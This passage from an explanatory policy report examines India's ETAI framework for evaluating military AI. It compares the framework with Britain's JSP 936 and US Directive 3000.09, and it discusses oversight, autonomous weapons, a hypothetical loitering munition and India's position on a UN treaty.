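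Two outside institutions could also check compliance. One is the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, which examines defence spending. In a 2022 report, it criticised DRDO for declaring projects successful when they had missed key objectives. Although that finding wasn't about AI, it is the best available reason for someone other than the developer to decide what counts as a pass. The auditor could ask which systems DRDO had assessed under ETAI and whether any had failed, without judging the software itself.

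Parliament has oversight powers but has hardly used them on AI. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas found only one AI-related intervention in the current lower house under a rule that lets members raise urgent matters. The firm proposes a joint committee of both houses on AI in general, which could take evidence under oath, demand documents and meet in private. The existing Standing Committee on Defence covers the budgets of the three services and the joint staff in its *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), so its members can ask each year what the forces spend on evaluating AI.

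Pandit and Kishore, writing for JSA, say ETAI aims to let military personnel, decision-makers and the public trust the technology. Soldiers and ministers might reasonably trust DRDO's word because they work with the agency, but the public has no such contact and would need to hear from someone with less at stake.

### The British directive

Britain has made its rules on military AI compulsory without passing a law. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, a month after ETAI's launch. A joint service publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces. The first part of JSP 936 is a directive that staff must follow, and anyone can download it.

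In that 2024 text, the ministry turns its ethical principles into duties for particular people. The main branches of British defence must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious cases upwards for approval. A British member of parliament can therefore ask whether the responsible officer approved a given system, while an Indian member asking about ETAI wouldn't know which officer to ask about.

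JSP 936 is still internal policy, which the ministry can rewrite without a vote, and most of the people who check compliance work for the ministry. It also wouldn't satisfy Gowri's demand for statutory penalties. But it suggests that India could fix much of the problem long before Parliament agreed on a law, by publishing an order that named responsible officers.

### The case for a voluntary framework

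Indian officials have generally preferred voluntary commitments on military AI. The Government of India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for international talks, supports "robust testing, evaluation, and certification norms" as a voluntary practice for states. IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* likewise describes India as favouring "flexible, voluntary commitments". Both papers concern obligations between states. A government can refuse foreign inspections of its weapons and still require its own laboratories to pass a test, so these positions don't commit India to a voluntary ETAI at home.

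The better argument for a voluntary framework is that it can be revised quickly. Business Standard, citing an American think tank, reports that Ukraine has cut the average time to acquire a new military capability from about 11 years to 18 months, and that Russia reworks its attack drones within weeks. Test criteria for AI will go out of date just as quickly. DRDO can revise a guideline whenever it learns of a new way to fool a camera, whereas the ministry began reforming its procurement procedure in 2025 and was still working on it in November 2026. A rigid legal standard could leave evaluators testing for outdated tricks, or keep useful equipment from soldiers who need it.

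Procurement contracts can make ETAI binding on suppliers while leaving DRDO free to improve the criteria. A contract can require a supplier to meet the version in force on the day of signing and to repeat the tests after each major update. The ministry has plenty of leverage to insist on this, since few companies would give up defence work to avoid a test. In October 2026 the defence secretary told Indian companies to expect some $20 billion to $25 billion a year in modernisation spending, with three-quarters of it reserved for them, according to Business Standard. Small start-ups might struggle with the cost, so the ministry would have to keep the requirements light for low-risk software.

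Secrecy is a weaker excuse for having no independent check, because the government can give security clearances to reviewers from outside DRDO, such as retired officers, university engineers or the national auditor's staff. They could read the full framework, watch a sample of assessments, and report privately to the defence minister. A one-page public version of their report could state how many systems they had reviewed and whether anyone had overruled them.

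## Does it address autonomous weapons?

ETAI's five published principles don't mention autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They also don't mention human control over an attack, responsibility for the use of force, or limits on what a weapon may do by itself. The unpublished criteria may cover all three, perhaps under safety, so this criticism applies only to the principles DRDO has announced.

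Searches found no one who makes this criticism of ETAI by name. Shaw's complaint comes closest, but it is about officers who trust a machine too much. *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (Madhavan, 2025), a paper for the Takshashila Institution, lists ETAI in a table of national policies on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but doesn't assess it. The criticism is therefore an inference from the list of principles.

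States argued for years about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the term, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though they had not yet published it.

### A hypothetical loitering munition

A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harop, is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an Indian company builds one with an AI model that picks out mobile air-defence radars in camera images, and DRDO evaluates it under ETAI. The tests below are invented.

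| Principle | What an evaluator could test | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | How often the model finds radars, and how often it mistakes other vehicles for them, in clear air, dust and smoke | Who decides that the error rate is low enough to attack near a village |
| Safety and security | Whether the warhead stays unarmed near the launch crew, and whether an enemy can take over the drone | Who can call off an attack, and until what moment |
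| Transparency | Whether the drone records the images and scores that led to an attack | Who answers for an error that the record reveals |
| Fairness | Whether the model errs more often in one region, because local water tankers look like radars to it | Whether a commander may send the drone there anyway |
| Privacy | Whether the company protected personal data in its training footage | Every question about the attack itself |

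The company could sell the munition in two versions. In one, the drone sends a picture to an operator, who must approve the attack. In the other, the drone attacks as soon as the model's confidence reaches 95%. Only the second is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but the model would get the same test scores in both.

Madhavan also argues that the risk of hitting the wrong target is "directly proportional" to a weapon's ability to loiter, because a loitering weapon comes across more possible targets. Suppose that the model mistakes one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a radar. A drone that sees 20 vehicles has about a 2% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.999²⁰). If it circles over a busy road for six hours and sees 720, the chance is about 51%. The risk grows a little more slowly than in direct proportion, and this calculation assumes that the errors are independent,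 which they rarely are. But the model is equally accurate on both flights, so the extra danger comes from the decision to let the drone fly for longer.

Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) recommends that weapons that can loiter for long periods have no autonomy in engaging targets. For high-risk systems, it recommends that the people who authorise an attack be able to stop any action. On land, it also calls for the weapon and its operators to coordinate so that they can recognise surrender. A model trained to find radars would not recognise that a radar's crew had walked out with their hands up.

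ETAI's principles leave three questions about the munition unanswered:

- **Who authorises the attack?** The officer who orders the launch knows the area but not which vehicle the drone will choose. Somebody has to decide whether that order covers every attack the drone then makes.
- **Who can abort it?** An operator needs a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. The designers must choose whether a drone that loses its link flies home, crashes harmlessly or carries on.
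- **Who answers for an error?** If the drone destroys a water tanker, the company, the evaluator and the commander could each blame another.

India may already require companies to disclose such weaknesses. Deepayan Basu Ray, who directs the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, said in December 2026 that India had described a rule of this kind at informal UN consultations. WebIndia123's *UN frameworks vital for equal voice on military AI rules* (2026) reports that the rule requires all developers of military AI to tell the government about any known biases and shortcomings. It does not quote Basu Ray naming ETAI or any legal basis for the rule. Under such a rule, the company would have to report the confusion over water tankers. The ministry would also have to pass the warning on to the officer who launches the drone.

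### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was written for weapons like this one. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The rules described here are from the 2023 text and may have changed since.

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't define "appropriate". An autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. This rule would make the munition's six-hour flight a design requirement rather than a habit.

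Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must follow the law of war. An officer could therefore find out who had approved the autonomous version of the munition, as under Britain's JSP 936.

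Madhavan's table lists the US directive on autonomy and India's ETAI in the same column, so a reader could mistake them for equivalents. ETAI is closer to the AI principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, which the table lists separately. Since the United States also keeps its general AI principles separate from its detailed rules on autonomy, ETAI's omission of autonomous weapons would matter much less if India had its own directive on them. Madhavan lists none, though a restricted one could exist.

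### India's position on a treaty

India has long held that existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is enough to govern autonomous weapons. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024), a Carnegie India paper, explains India's reasoning that the law regulates what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. Armies may use lasers, for example, but a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans lasers that blind people. States have also agreed that human operators remain responsible for autonomous weapons, which in India's view weakens the case for new rules.

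India called a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature and wanted states to agree on a definition first. It pointed to the draft convention on terrorism it proposed in 1996, which states never adopted because they couldn't agree on how to define terrorism. In the meantime, it supported a political declaration.

Military interests probably matter as well. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024) notes that autonomous systems could help India watch remote borders and could keep working where information is cut off. Using weapons in those conditions makes human control harder, because operators can't stop a weapon after losing contact with it.

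Madhavan agrees that a treaty is premature but thinks India's caution serves it badly. China has strong reasons to build autonomous weapons and might share them with Pakistan, so Madhavan wants India to promote non-binding rules on human accountability now and a treaty once those rules have spread.

India's position has moved since the Carnegie India papers. It voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, arguing that the CCW's expert group was already addressing the issue. In its *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025), India supported a ban on using weapons that are fully autonomous and "cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. This is a small concession, because using such a weapon would already be illegal. In November 2025 it voted for a new resolution on the subject. In its explanation of that vote, India (2025) thanked the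 sponsors for trying to meet its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum.

A year later the CCW's 128 parties, including India, agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision needed consensus, so India at least didn't block it. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", and campaigners called the result watered down. The instrument may not be binding, so India could support it without giving up its position on a treaty.

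India also uses the term "existing law" fairly narrowly. Explaining another vote in November 2025, on military AI in general, India (2025) said that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in armed conflicts. Basu Ray, by contrast, counts human rights law among the foundations of the UN's work on the subject.

India has been cautious about the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in 2023. According to Bhatt and Bharadwaj, it didn't endorse the first summit's call to action or join a separate American-led declaration. In June 2026, India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that initiatives among smaller groups of states carried a "real risk of fragmentation", NDTV reported. He wanted these initiatives to strengthen the UN's processes, not replace them. Yet India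 co-sponsored that meeting, which the UN convened with the Netherlands and South Korea, and Basu Ray praised India's participation in REAIM. A country can attend a summit without endorsing its declaration, and neither report mentions an Indian endorsement.

### What Indian officials say about human control

Indian officials often stress human control, but they present it separately from ETAI. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, India calls human judgement and oversight "essential" in one paragraph and lists ETAI's five principles in another. Singh said in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", and India held a side event the same day to present its framework. India's foreign secretary mentioned the framework in February 2026 and added that nuclear decisions would stay under human control, according to News On AIR (2026).

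India has also accepted ideas abroad that are more detailed than ETAI's principles. It chaired the CCW's expert group while the group developed its eleven guiding principles. Pradhan (2025) summarises these as calling for human responsibility in decisions to use force, a responsible chain of human command, and legal reviews throughout a weapon's life.

The choice between "judgement" and "control" may matter. In September 2025 the chair of the expert group proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement". India (2025) pointed out that the group had already agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. A commander who studies a map before launching a munition has used judgement, whereas control suggests that somebody can still stop it an hour later. India may simply have wanted to keep wording everyone had accepted.

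Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff, said in February 2026 that India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. The law would specify which military functions AI may assist, which it may make recommendations on, and which must always remain human decisions, distinctions that none of ETAI's five principles makes.

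Two days later Shinghal described a commander whose AI system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander asked what information the system lacked. Civilians had begun evacuating minutes earlier, and the system had misidentified them as enemy troops. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) doesn't make clear whether this really happened, but the example illustrates how a system can pass every accuracy test and still lack a crucial fact. Shinghal also wanted evaluators to test AI weapons amid dust, smoke and deception, which fits ETAI's principle of robustness well. He doesn't mention ETAI in the account of either speech.

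### Should a testing framework cover human control?

The best defence of ETAI is that it assesses systems, while the law and military orders govern how people use them. A factory test of a rifle doesn't determine when a soldier may fire it. ETAI must also apply to spare-parts software, where a principle on the use of force would be irrelevant. The ministry has looked at autonomous weapons in a separate pilot study, which raised questions of control and accountability, according to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*.

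India has asked at the UN for rules that cover the uses of military AI, not the technology, which partly supports this division. But India also offers ETAI's principles as a basis for those rules, and principles about a system's qualities give little guidance on how it should be used.

The argument against the division is that engineers decide much of what a human can control. Whatever their orders, operators can't abort an attack if the munition has no radio link, or if the target appears on the screen two seconds before impact. If nobody checks for these limits during testing, the officer who launches the drone may be the first to discover them. For weapons, this is the stronger argument. DRDO could address it without adding a sixth principle. Under the existing safety principle, evaluators could measure how often operators stop a mistaken attack in time while an enemy jams the link. If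 the unpublished criteria include such a test, DRDO has already filled much of the gap.

Indian commentators disagree about how long a human should stay involved. Gowri describes AI adoption in three stages. People first take part throughout (human in the loop), then supervise and step in when necessary (on the loop), and finally, once they trust the system enough, leave it to run alone (out of the loop). Gowri cites an article on business data governance for these stages and doesn't apply them to weapons. If the armed forces did apply them to the munition, a good ETAI result could become the reason to remove the operator. Shinghal's objection would still stand, because even a more accurate machine can't take responsibility for its mistakes.

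Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs, writing in Deccan Herald, want India to push for binding international norms that include a human veto, audit trails and clear command responsibility. They don't mention ETAI. They warn that retraining a model can change a weapon's behaviour without changing its appearance, so a single legal review before purchase isn't enough. The treaty article they cite on such reviews is in a 1977 protocol that India hasn't joined. Gowri also favours repeated assessment after deployment, but as a step towards autonomy, whereas Sharma and Vishnoi want a person to keep the veto.
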